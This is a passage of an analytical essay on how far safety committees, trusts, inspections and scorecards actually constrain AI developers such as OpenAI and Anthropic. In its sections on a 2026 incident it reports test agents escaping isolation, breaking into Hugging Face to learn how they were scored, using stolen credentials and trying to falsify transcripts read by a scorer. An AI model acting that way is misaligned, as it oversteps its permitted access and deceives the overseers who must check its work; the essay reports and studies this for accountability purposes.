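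Microsoft made the threat believable. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, supplied its computers, and heard of the dismissal only just before the public did. The following Monday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group at Microsoft, and their colleagues could expect jobs there too. Nobody had the legal power to remove OpenAI's directors, but if they had stayed, they would have been governing a nearly empty company while the same people built the same technology at Microsoft, with no nonprofit in charge.

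The directors also hurt their own case by giving no examples of what Altman had done, so employees who might have sided with them had only one vague sentence to go on. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the directors agreed to bring him back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the episode for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that the board had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. The board's power to dismiss him was of little use once the staff and the largest investor refused to accept the decision.

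A safety decision at OpenAI might have gone differently. WilmerHale found that the dispute came from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about the safety of a product. A one-month delay to one model, with the reasons explained, would have been much easier for staff to accept than the removal of their boss on a Friday afternoon. The OpenAI board had no history of smaller interventions that might have got people used to it saying no.

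### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In May 2024 OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee and made Altman one of its members. The committee reviewed the company's safety processes for 90 days, and its recommendations included making the committee independent. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The Decoder reported that management would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases and that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release.

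The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI made concessions to the attorneys general over its restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists them. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. It belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board. But he may attend that board's meetings, and he receives all the information its directors receive, including any about safety.

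These terms address two weaknesses of the 2023 board. The chair no longer has to rely on an executive to confide in him, at least about matters that reach the company's directors. And if OpenAI tried to abolish the committee after an unwelcome decision, it would have to explain itself to two officials with the power to sue.

Kolter said in an interview carried by Fortune (2025) that the agreements mostly confirmed powers his committee already had. He described one of these powers as the ability to "request delays", which sounds weaker than the power to require them. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential.

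Six months later, on 12 May 2026, Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay". He said that its questions or requests for data had held up a model before the final review many other times, and that there had been no pushback. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging.

This is the best public evidence that a safety committee at an AI developer has changed what the company did. By Kolter's account, the models would have come out sooner without the committee. But he didn't say which models it delayed, for how long or why, so a delay could have been anything from a two-day wait for a missing test result to a two-month wait that let a competitor launch first. The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because management may have accepted the committee's authority, or the committee may never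 have asked for anything management badly wanted to refuse. Kolter also chairs the committee, so he has some interest in it looking effective.

The committee has few resources for using its powers. Its members are part-time directors, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money, though it still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part that "ensures safety".

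An incident that summer showed how much a committee might need to know. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when AI agents it meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible for the break-in.

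It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. Its remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it could have asked for the tests to stop. But a committee that hears from management mainly before launches may not hear about a decision engineers make on a Saturday in July. OpenAI asked the committee to oversee the investigation, which is useful, but only after the break-in.

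The committee also might not survive a fight with the company. As of September, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the company's board, although the agreements required a second by late October. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. If the committee blocked an important model, most of the people who would have to defend the committee would also be responsible for the company that wanted to sell the model.

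### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's equivalent, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, works mainly by choosing directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of stock, Class T, which lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes how the number of directors they could elect was to rise in stages as time passed and the company raised money.

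The trustees can't stop a release themselves, but they can appoint directors who might and remove any who won't. This is a slow way to influence a particular decision, especially since the directors they appoint are free to disagree with them. However, the trustees own no shares, so they are harder to pressure than OpenAI's employees were in 2023, because they lose no money if the company's value falls.

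From the start, a large enough supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explained. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, on AI Lab Watch, argues that Anthropic has never shown that the Trust could do anything the stockholders disliked. The Trust's appointment of Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, doesn't show this either, because few investors would object to him.

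By October 2026 the Trust was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of those four had been empty since a director resigned in May. Its appointees therefore held three of the six occupied seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) says that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could normally break a tie. The Trust could have gained a majority by filling the empty seat. The post also points out that the agreement governing the Trust was not public, which made it hard for outsiders to know how stockholders could override it.

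The February 2026 version of Anthropic's safety policy gives the Trust a more direct role. Normally, management approves Risk Reports and the Trust only receives them. But Anthropic might justify going ahead partly by arguing that its model would add little to the total risk because competitors' models are already dangerous. If that argument "plays a major role", the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

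It is sensible to require another signature here, because a company under commercial pressure will find "everyone else is doing it" persuasive. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, would presumably decide whether the comparison with competitors played a major role. If the officer decides it didn't, the officer and the chief executive can approve the report without the trustees. An officer who wanted to avoid the trustees could argue that the model is safe enough by itself.

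The Trust also cannot veto changes to the policy. The board only has to consult it, so the directors could abolish the Trust's approval role over its objections. The Trust could respond by replacing the directors it had appointed, but the company might already have released the model by then.

GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have required the board to approve every model above a certain level of ability. Routine reviews would take up directors' time and might become a formality, but they would also give directors practice. A refusal would seem less hostile from directors who had already approved some models and sent others back.

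### What the share sale changes

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that American companies file before such a sale, divides its stock into five classes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the other directors |
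| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| A | Public investors, among others | General matters, one vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Only Class A shares are for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), so investors who want higher profits can't outvote the founders, however many shares they buy. This removes one obvious danger to the Trust, that outside investors would gather enough votes to dismantle it.

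The founders, by contrast, can overrule the Trust if the employees join them, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to take over after that. He thinks the Trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

If he has read the filing correctly, an alliance like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 would have a formal way to win at Anthropic. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, and might side with the trustees. But many of them will own shares whose price depends on the next model, and they will know the founders much better than they know the Trust. The design makes most sense if investors are the main threat, and offers less protection against founders who persuade themselves that a risky release is necessary.

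A public company faces pressure from its share price as well as from votes. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the sale to put increasing strain on the arrangement. If the Trust's directors held back a model, the share price could fall within minutes, and employees would see how much money the decision had cost them.

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Reuters reported in *Who controls powerful AI?*, carried by KSL, that its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the Trust fills. According to the same report, the Trust's power over the board exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule requiring an independent nominating committee, and the company is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.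 Amodei is one of the founders whom the Trust was meant to limit, and she couldn't have had this role without the exemption.

### Two committees that stopped something

Drug companies have long worked with committees that can end a project worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In a large clinical trial, neither the doctors nor the company usually knows which patients are getting the drug. A data and safety monitoring board of outside experts sees the results as they come in and advises the company to stop the trial if the drug is doing harm.

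In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a heart drug on which it had spent about $800 million, in some 15,000 patients. On 30 November its chief executive told investors that torcetrapib would be one of the most important drugs of its generation. On 2 December the monitoring board told the company that 82 patients taking the drug had died, against 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial and abandoned the drug that day.

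Formally, the monitoring board could only make a recommendation. But it knew more than the company did, whereas OpenAI's committee depends on briefings from the people it oversees. The board could also point to a count of deaths, which anyone could understand. If Pfizer had continued the trial and more patients had died, the courts and the drug regulator would have learned that it had ignored a warning. Evidence about AI risk is rarely as clear, so a safety committee at an AI developer would find it harder to get its recommendations followed, even with the same access to information.

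Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a committee with less formal power. In 2019 its AI ethics board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed not to. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools anyway. The board objected publicly, nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

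The ethics board had no power to stop the drones, and most of its members eventually resigned. It may still have achieved more than OpenAI's directors did in 2023, because everyone knew what it objected to and it didn't face a mass threat by employees to quit, as the directors did. There was also a wider public outcry, so the resignations may not be why the chief executive changed his mind.

### What would show that a committee binds

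The most obvious evidence that a committee has real power is that it has refused a project management really wanted. The evidence is stronger if the same members are in place a year later and have refused something else. The OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman was a dramatic use of power, but it would not meet this second standard, because most of the directors who voted for it left the board when he returned.

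Committees are likely to delay releases more often than they block them, but outsiders can learn little from a delay unless they know the planned and actual release dates. If they knew that OpenAI had moved a model's release from 3 March to 24 March because the committee wanted another test, they could start to judge what the committee had changed and what the company had lost by waiting. When a committee sets conditions on a release, outsiders could judge its influence by comparing the final safeguards with management's first draft. A committee that gets a monitoring system added to every model may do more good than one that blocks a single release.

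Recorded dissent is useful even when the dissenters lose. Axon's eight-to-four vote showed that members understood the proposal and were willing to oppose it.

Companies have some good reasons to keep these records private, since a description of why a model was unsafe might help someone misuse it. Most of those reasons weaken once the problem is fixed. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose when and how its committee used its powers, and to do so in the annual public report required by the company's agreements with the attorneys general. Even a list of dates and conditions, with the technical details removed, would reveal far more than Kolter's few sentences in court.

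## Inspection by people with access

Even a full list of the decisions made by OpenAI's safety committee would be OpenAI's own account, but someone with access to the company's records could check it. *Inspection* is the examination of actual practice by someone with access to it. Meyer and Rowan noted that organisations that adopt rules for show tend to avoid inspection.

Suppose a care home has a rule that two nurses must check every dose of strong medicine. At night there is usually only one nurse on duty, so she signs for both. The staff know this and the manager suspects it, but the residents' families see only the policy framed in the hall. Then an inspector compares the signatures with the staff rota and finds that the second nurse was not on duty most nights.

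Someone who can close the home now knows about the gap, and the manager can't claim ignorance of it. She will probably hire another nurse, and may do so before a visit if she expects one. But the inspection would achieve little unless the inspector saw the home's practice as well as its written policy, and reported what he saw to someone with power over the home rather than only to the manager.

### Factories that promised to police themselves

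Companies that join the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy programme agree to monitor their own compliance with environmental law and report any violations they find, in return for lower penalties. A company could easily join for the lower penalties and then make little effort to find violations.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep their promises. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. Facilities were more likely to keep their promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had promised without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their promise.

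Surveillance helped and threats didn't. This may be because a regulator who visits often will find out whether a company is keeping its promise, while a threat may produce only a signature. Short and Toffel think that companies police themselves partly because they believe they should, and that threats can undermine this motive. Companies that signed only under threat may also have been the least willing to begin with. Nobody assigned the threats or the surveillance at random, so the study can't fully separate these explanations.

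Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement that deters companies with penalties. Their finding that voluntary promises worked worst at facilities with poor records, where they were most needed, is a strong reason to agree.

A companion paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008), found that facilities that had committed to police themselves had, on average, fewer accidents that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then inspected them less. The evidence for both effects was strong among facilities with clean records and absent among those with worse ones. Regulators therefore seem to have been good at telling which promises to trust. But if close surveillance helps make companies keep their promises, regulators who reward good behaviour with fewer inspections may gradually weaken that behaviour.

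Toffel and Short also note that most earlier studies had found little connection between joining a self-regulation scheme and measurable improvement. They argue that a promise is evidence about a company only if a bad company would find it too burdensome to fake. Reporting your own violations is fairly burdensome, while adopting a code of conduct takes little effort. By that standard, an AI developer's safety framework is little evidence about the developer until someone checks whether the developer follows it.

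### Who pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting plants must have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution could expect to lose the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different auditing system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules. They assigned an auditor to each of these plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technical staff repeated the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

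Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). Repeat measurements showed that 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest people.

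The plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The fall was modest compared with the differences between plants, but most of it came from the worst polluters. An honest report could do a plant serious harm, because the regulator could close the plant or cut off its water and electricity.

The researchers changed several things together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid and how much from the repeat measurements. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same economists, suggests that more inspections alone achieve less. In that experiment, randomly chosen plants in Gujarat were inspected more than twice as often as others, but their compliance improved only slightly. The regulator was already aiming its visits at the worst polluters, and many of the extra visits went to plants it was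 unlikely to punish severely.

Ordinary government inspections did better in California, where the state's workplace safety agency randomly chooses some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The researchers found no sign that inspection hurt employment, sales or company survival.

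Workplaces were chosen for inspection at random, so this is good evidence that inspection itself made them safer. The reduction was worthwhile, although inspection prevented fewer than one in ten injuries. Gujarat and California also both had outcomes that could be counted. AI safety inspectors have no comparable figure, but they can check simpler things, such as whether a filter is switched on.

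### When the audit becomes part of the show

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that inspection can become ceremonial too. Audits had spread through British hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors can't watch everybody work, so they often examine the organisation's system for controlling the work instead. A university might pass because it has a procedure for reviewing lectures, even though no auditor has attended a lecture.

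The university learns to produce the documents that auditors want, and gives the job to an office that doesn't interfere with the lecturers. The audit then reassures people but gives them little information. Power also described the opposite danger, that lecturers start teaching whatever is easiest to document for the audit. The audit has then changed teaching, but the students may be worse off.

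Western clothing brands send auditors to check conditions at their suppliers' factories, and managers there have often known when the auditors were coming. Some prepared by keeping a second set of time records to show the auditors and coaching workers on what to say. In September 2012 a fire killed more than 250 people at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi with barred windows and locked exits. A few weeks earlier the factory had received SA8000 certification, an international mark of decent working conditions.

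Auditors may also become less demanding as they get to know a factory. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits and found that auditors recorded fewer violations at factories they had visited before, though conditions may have improved between visits.

### Who can look inside an AI developer

Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. One, the yearly check on procedure, is close to what Power described, since the reviewer can confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time without judging whether the report was right.

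The other kind does cover substance, but Anthropic has to arrange it in only two cases. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. The second is when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the risk. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations do this sort of work.

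The rules for choosing a reviewer are fairly strict. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Their income and reputation also shouldn't depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. The February 2026 version of the policy only required Anthropic to consult the Trust about the choice. Since April, Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval, which moves the arrangement a little closer to Gujarat's. The policy doesn't specify who pays the reviewer.

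Reviewers get a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to comment. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. But their main evidence is a document that Anthropic wrote. Together they must cover every section, but the policy gives them no right to search the company's systems for anything Anthropic left out.

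Government institutes can test the models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are publicly funded, so they don't rely on developers for income. But developers must agree to give them access, and neither institute can order a company to withhold a model. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

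This was useful and shows that a government inspector can change what a developer does, but it was an easy case because OpenAI wanted secure software as much as CAISI did. A harder case would be a finding that a model needed another two months of work before release.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has had similar access and a similar dependence on the companies. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR assessed whether the model could pose a catastrophic risk of escaping human control. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. The checklist is a sensible way to learn about things METR couldn't see, but it relies on the developer's word.

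In the European Union, developers of the most capable models have to report serious incidents to the AI Office within 15 days, and the worst within two. The European Commission confirmed in September 2026 that it had received a report from OpenAI about agents that had hijacked a German wiki, according to Fortune (2026). Such a report shows officials where to look, but it is again the company's own account. The AI Act also lets the AI Office demand access to a model and evaluate it, which is much closer to an inspection.

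### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed outside look at an AI developer so far came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test in July 2026. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study what the agents had done and why. METR reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

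Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They read messages and files that the agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, more than 70,000 in all. They also read about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had originally planned a two-day visit and selected about 285 transcripts for it. After the three researchers pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much larger one.

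They could check some of the evidence themselves. They picked 100 messages at random, tried to find the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This check is a bit like repeating an auditor's measurements in Gujarat, and it makes it much less likely that OpenAI had handed over only the flattering transcripts.

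The investigation also improved on OpenAI's first account. In July, The Decoder reported OpenAI's explanation that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that they had broken in mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI was still investigating and might have reached the same conclusion alone, but an outside team with access could at least check the company's explanation against the agents' reasoning.

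OpenAI set the dates and the list of questions, and the investigators could not examine what went wrong during earlier training or how agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure after the attack. They also could not judge OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. As Fortune (2026) noted, the account of what happened before and after the attack comes from OpenAI's own report. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

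These exclusions matter because the break-in raised doubts about how well OpenAI supervised its agents, while METR mostly answered questions about the agents themselves. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI after the break-in whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer, according to Fortune.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that the investigators couldn't use, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. That may have been a wise precaution, but it meant they couldn't rerun the model to see what it would do in slightly different circumstances. They also had far too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on that same model.

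METR acknowledges that its AI analysts made mistakes that nobody caught for some time, and that they tended to take the side of the agents they were reading about. One analyst failed to make clear that an agent had been malicious when it used stolen credentials to submit harmful code under an innocent description. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies, but weren't confident that they would have noticed them.

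The agents also prepared for a kind of inspection by looking for ways to falsify their transcripts, which they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made one command look like another. These experiments were small and obvious. But while a factory manager has to keep a second set of books himself, the models under inspection at an AI developer might falsify the records without anyone at the company knowing.

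METR accepted no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated at the front that it had noted in the text any removal important to its conclusions. This is a useful protection because readers would at least know that something was missing.

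The more serious pressure on METR was its need to be invited again. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from letting investigators in. It says that these concerns affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but that it stands by its conclusions. Few auditors admit this much, but a developer that decides whether to invite METR back still has some of the power over it that a factory owner in Gujarat had over his auditor.

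### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | What the inspector examines | Who can act on the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New audits in Gujarat | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Pollution at the plant | A regulator that can close the plant |
| Safety inspections in California | The state | Taxpayers | The workplace | A state agency that can impose fines |
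| Anthropic's yearly review | Anthropic | Anthropic | Whether it followed its own procedures | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's external review | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval | Not specified | A nearly complete Risk Report | Anthropic's management, board and Trust |
| UK and US government institutes | The government, if the developer agrees | Taxpayers | Models and their safeguards | Mainly the developer |
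| METR's investigation | OpenAI | METR, with free use of OpenAI's models | Messages, transcripts and interviews | Mainly OpenAI |

Every AI inspector in the table depends on the developer for access, and none can impose a penalty. These are bigger weaknesses than funding, since the government institutes have public money and METR turned down a fee. Publication may partly make up for them, because a critical report could prompt a regulator to act or help someone suing the company. Short and Toffel's results suggest that a developer which already takes its policy seriously might improve under this sort of inspection, while one with a poor record probably wouldn't.

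OpenAI holds the transcripts, so nobody outside the company can easily repeat METR's work. In Gujarat, auditors knew that someone else might measure the same chimney. An AI developer could arrange a similar check by letting a different team re-examine a random sample of the evidence.

Developers can reasonably object that inspectors might leak trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. Heidy Khlaaf, who used to work at OpenAI and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, replies that inspectors already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. According to The Decoder, METR has called for developers to log serious incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate them, or at least review the company's investigation. If that became routine, developers would find it harder to decide case by case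 whether to let outsiders see an embarrassing failure.

Some useful inspections would need very little access. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not disclose that the filters were off for its contractors, but an inspector with a contractor's login could have checked by entering a forbidden question and seeing whether the filter blocked it.

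## Judgement by outsiders: rankings, press and campaigners

*Outside scrutiny* comes from people who have no login to a company's systems. They can't check a contractor's filter, but they can read what the company publishes or what somebody leaks, compare it with what other companies publish, and report what they find to the customers, job applicants and officials the company depends on. They don't need anyone's permission, so the company can't stop them by refusing to invite them back.

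Outside scrutiny can change what an organisation does, but mostly where outsiders can see it. If a magazine judges universities partly by the number of books in their libraries, the universities will probably buy more books. The count won't show whether anyone reads them, and the universities may take the money from something the magazine doesn't measure.

### Law schools and their rank

*U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. Its formula combines surveys of each school's reputation with figures such as entrance test scores, graduates' employment and spending per student. *The Discipline of Rankings* (2009), by the sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland, examines how the rankings affected the schools. They interviewed more than a hundred administrators and professors from a wide range of schools.

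The law schools couldn't put someone in charge of rankings and go on teaching as before, as Meyer and Rowan's theory suggests a school would. A committee or a plan can satisfy an accreditor, but rankings are calculated only from figures. Applicants, employers, former students and the university's president could all see a school's rank. If good applicants went to a higher-ranked rival, the school's test scores fell, which could push its rank down again. A school that stayed the same could also drop because others had improved.

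The ranking was harder to dismiss because it dominated. Sauder and Espeland point out that business schools could more easily discount a bad result because several publications rank them differently.

They explain how the ranking got into daily work using Michel Foucault's idea that people who might be watched at any moment begin to supervise themselves. An admissions officer choosing between two applicants knew what each would do to the school's median test score, and nobody had to order her to take the one with the higher score. Deans who thought the ranking was nonsense still learned the formula, because they could lose students, donations or their job if the school fell. Some administrators came to enjoy trying to beat the ranking. Even its opponents were drawn in, since they had to study it closely to argue against it.

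Much of this effort improved the figures but not the education. Some schools moved students with low scores into part-time programmes, which the magazine did not count at the time. Some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs. Schools also sent glossy brochures to people who might fill in the reputation survey, and shifted scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores. A few schools lied, and in 2012 the American Bar Association fined the University of Illinois $250,000 because its law school had published false grades and test scores.

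The ranking bound the schools in the sense used here, even though they had not adopted it as a rule. Staff consulted the formula, chose different students because of it, and gave up other things they valued. The evidence is mostly what staff said, and a dean has a motive to blame a magazine for an unpopular decision. However, an earlier statistical study by Sauder and Ryon Lancaster found that applicants responded to changes in rank, so the pressure on the schools was real.

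Law schools also found it hard to leave the rankings. Yale and Harvard stopped sending the magazine data in November 2022, and many others followed. The magazine ranked them anyway, using figures that law schools have to report to their accreditor.

### What companies leave out

Most companies have more choice than a law school about which figures to publish. A company under pressure to report on the environment can write at length about office recycling and leave out what its factory discharges into the local river.

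*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) measured how selectively 4,750 public companies based in 45 countries reported their environmental impacts, using data from 2004 to 2007. For each company, it compared the share of impacts reported with the share of environmental damage those impacts caused. A company with ten kinds of impact might report eight and look very open, while the two it left out did 70% of the damage.

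Although they had the most to hide, the more damaging companies were less likely to report selectively, especially in countries where they faced more scrutiny and were more exposed to global norms. Marquis and colleagues favour the explanation that campaigners watch the worst polluters closely, so a flattering report is more likely to backfire.

This is encouraging evidence for scrutiny, but countries with active campaigners differ from others in many ways, and the figures for damage that companies didn't report are estimates. The evidence also covers only what companies disclosed, so it doesn't show whether they polluted less. The critics also had some idea of what was missing. An analyst can estimate a cement maker's emissions from its output, but has no similar way to estimate how well an AI developer guards its models.

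### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on AI, such as testing models for dangers, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-made images. Apple signed in 2024. The White House set up no way of checking whether the companies kept them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them using only what each company had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on about 76% of the answers and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

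The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

Companies did best on labelling AI-made audio and images, with an average of 92%. But half of them made no such models and mostly got the points automatically. The eight that made them still averaged 84%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven of 16 scored zero and nobody got more than two-thirds.) They also scored poorly, at 34%, on rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

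A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good security and good reasons not to describe it. Some points were also generous, such as the one Meta got for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of the abuse.

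The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would want to advertise anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed two months later, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were a better fit for what the first group already did. They recommend that companies report what they did differently because of a commitment, which matters most in judging whether it bound them.

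### Scorecards that disagree

Several groups now grade AI developers regularly. The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings. The evidence included company documents, press reports, the results of public safety tests and answers to the institute's own questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each choosing their own weightings.

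Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure". It also gives credit for answering its questionnaire and for endorsing a call it organised in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. Both criteria are defensible, but a company could lose marks on them without being any less careful.

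Companies do disclose facts in the questionnaire that they had not advertised. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that it had been using a model widely inside the company for some time before outside testing was completed.

Two other scorecards are narrower. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the text of 12 frontier safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. They found that a company copying the best part of every rival's framework would score 54%, three times the median. They also warn that much of the wording is too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept to it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on how much they reveal about matters such as training data, computing power and the effects of their models.

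| Scorecard | Evidence | Highest | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | What companies had published by the end of 2024 | OpenAI, 83% | 53% |
| Stelling and colleagues | The text of safety frameworks | Anthropic, 35% | 18% (median) |
| Wan and colleagues | Companies' own reports, or public information where they sent none | IBM, 95 out of 100 | 41 |
| Future of Life Institute | Published material, press reports, safety tests and a questionnaire | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 | 1.27 |

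The scorecards have different winners because they measure different things. IBM, for example, is extremely open about how it builds its models, but scored zero on protecting their weights in the White House study. This puts AI developers in the position of business schools rather than law schools, whose deans could not be relaxed about a middling rank. A company that does badly on one list can point to another, and customers may not look at any of them. Wan and colleagues found that five of the largest developers all finished in the middle of their index. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

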